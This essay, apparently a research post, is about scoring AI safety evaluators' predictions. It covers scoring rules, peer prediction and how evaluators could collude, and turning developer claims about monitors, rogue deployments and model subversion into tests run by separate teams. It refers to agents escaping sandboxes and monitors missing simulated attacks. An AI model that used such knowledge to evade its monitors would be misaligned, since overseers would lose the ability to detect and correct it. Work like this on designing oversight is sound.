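The Brier rule also barely distinguishes between small probabilities. If a catastrophe happens, an evaluator that had put the risk at 1% loses 0.98, and one that had put it at 0.01% loses 0.9998, although the first thought it a hundred times more likely. A logarithmic rule separates them better. Its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the evaluator gave to what happened, so the two would lose 4.6 and 9.2. But these losses have no upper limit, so an evaluator that said 0% could lose an infinite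 amount. Witkowski and colleagues also showed that, under similar technical conditions, no honest lottery can consistently favor the forecaster who does better under the logarithmic rule.

Nobody may survive a real catastrophe to collect a payout for predicting it, so evaluators should also predict more common events that would have to happen first, such as an agent escaping its sandbox (the sealed-off environment where it runs) or a monitor missing a simulated attack. Predicting these well shows that an evaluator understands the safeguards, but not that it can tell a 1% chance of catastrophe from a 5% one.

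### Outcomes that safeguards prevent

If a developer cancels a release because of a warning, nobody can score predictions about that release. Evaluators could instead make conditional predictions, one for a release with the current safeguards and one for a release with stronger ones. The funder would score whichever prediction applied and drop the other.

This gives evaluators a new way to cheat, which is to forecast disaster under the current safeguards. Such a forecast may persuade the developer never to use those safeguards, so the forecast would never be scored. An alarmist could repeat this indefinitely. Developers may also distort the comparison by adding safeguards mainly to models that already worry them, which would make the safeguards look ineffective.

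A contained experiment avoids both problems. A separate team would draw a random fifth of the predictions and test them on preserved copies of the model, including versions that the developer decided not to release. The team could therefore test a warning even if the developer had acted on it. The funder would count each tested prediction five times, so that every prediction has the same expected effect on the evaluator's pay as if the team had tested all of them. Experiments can't cover everything, because some predictions are too dangerous to test even in a sandbox and others depend on how millions of customers would use the model.

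### Questions that never resolve

Some questions may never get an answer, such as whether a model has a hidden goal it would pursue if it were more capable. A funder could ask a panel of experts to decide in a year, but evaluators would then predict the panel's opinion. If the panel shares the field's usual assumptions, scoring evaluators against its decision rewards herding.

Peer prediction scores evaluators against one another when nobody knows the truth. The crudest version pays an evaluator for matching a randomly chosen colleague. Suppose the public thinks a model is 10% likely to be dangerous, and each evaluator's tests are right 80% of the time. An evaluator whose test indicates danger thinks there is only a 38% chance that its colleague's test did too, so it expects to earn more by reporting "safe".

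A better version corrects for this by scoring the prediction that the evaluator's verdict implies. If the evaluator says "danger", the organiser infers that the evaluator sees a 38% chance of its colleague saying "danger" too. If it says "safe", the inferred chance is 22%. The organiser then applies the Brier rule to that probability, using the colleague's actual verdict as the outcome. After a bad test result, an evaluator expects to lose 0.237 if it honestly says "danger" and 0.265 if it says "safe". Honesty is now the better choice, provided that the colleague is honest too and the organiser knows both the prior and how accurate the tests are.

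But the evaluators can all do better if they all always say "safe", whatever they find. Each then loses only 0.05, compared with an average of 0.19 if everyone is honest.

To discourage this, the organiser can look at many AI models together. An evaluator gains a point for matching its colleague on the same model and loses a point if its verdict on one model matches its colleague's verdict on a different one. Always saying "safe" then earns nothing, because the two cancel out. Evaluators can still coordinate on anything that varies from model to model, though. Suppose they all repeat the developer's own verdict, and the developer calls one model in ten dangerous:

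| What all the evaluators do | Average loss, one model at a time | Average reward, comparing across models |
|---|---|---|
| Report what their tests show | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Always say "safe" | 0.05 | 0 |
| Repeat the developer's verdict | 0.08 | 0.18 |

Under the improved version, repeating what the developer says earns nearly three times as much as honest testing. Evaluators could coordinate on this without conspiring, because they all read the developer's risk report and each could guess that the others would rely on it.

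Peer prediction is therefore too risky to use alone in such a small field. It would be safer if the organiser also included some models in which it had planted flaws it could prove were there. Evaluators wouldn't know in advance which models these were, so any that agreed on a convenient answer would get them wrong. This check is still imperfect, because evaluators may be good at finding planted flaws but bad at finding those that arise on their own.

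### Turn safety claims into predictions

Scoring predictions requires specific questions, and Apollo Research has proposed a design that could supply them. Embedded evaluators would try to verify or falsify particular safety claims made by the developer. Its paper *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims about whether a developer's models try to subvert their own alignment and control. According to the paper, the developer must be able to say confidently that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests found no tendency towards it, that models never attempted it while working inside the company, and that anyone monitoring a model's reasoning would notice it.

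In November, *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) added six claims about the software that monitors a company's agents. Three of the claims are that the monitors cover every setting in which the company uses agents, would detect a rogue deployment, and are themselves trusted.

These claims are more precise than "the risk is low", but most aren't yet predictions that someone could score. They could become so if the evaluator committed in advance to a number and a separate team did the checking:

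| Developer's claim | What the evaluator could predict | How a separate team could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors cover all internal use | The chance that a random sample of 500 agent sessions includes an unmonitored one | Compare the session records with the monitoring records |
| Monitors would detect a rogue deployment | The share of 50 simulated attacks that the monitors will catch within a day | Run the attacks without telling the monitoring staff when |
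| Models never attempted subversion at work | The chance that a second review of 3,000 transcripts finds an attempt | Review the transcripts without seeing the first team's verdicts |
| Training didn't reward subversion | The chance that a second team finds a training task where subversion scored higher than obedience | Search a random sample of tasks for a fixed number of days |

The attack test would be the easiest to run. In three weeks at Anthropic in March, METR found several previously unknown weaknesses in the company's monitoring, so there are weaknesses for such a test to find. Any team running simulated attacks should keep them secret from the evaluator as well, since an evaluator that knows the attacks isn't predicting anything.

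The claim that models never attempted subversion is much harder to establish, because one clear attempt would disprove it and no sample can rule one out. If reviewers find no attempts in 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts, and they never miss one, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about one session in 1,000 contains an attempt. Out of a million sessions, nearly 1,000 could still contain one. An evaluator should report that limit alongside its prediction, or a good score on the sample will make the broader claim look better supported than it is.

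Whoever chooses the questions can also distort the scores. An evaluator could choose questions whose answers are nearly certain, and a developer could offer only claims it expected to pass. All the evaluators should therefore answer the same list of questions, with some from each evaluator, some from the developer and some from an outside critic.

Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. Each report could give the results of the last quarter's predictions and state that new ones have been sealed. With 20 shared questions a quarter, an evaluator would answer 80 in a year, although questions about the same model would count for less than the same number of independent questions.

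The developer should seal its own answers to the same questions. If it publicly claims that its monitors would detect a rogue deployment but privately expects them to miss a third of the simulated attacks, readers will learn something important before anyone runs the test.
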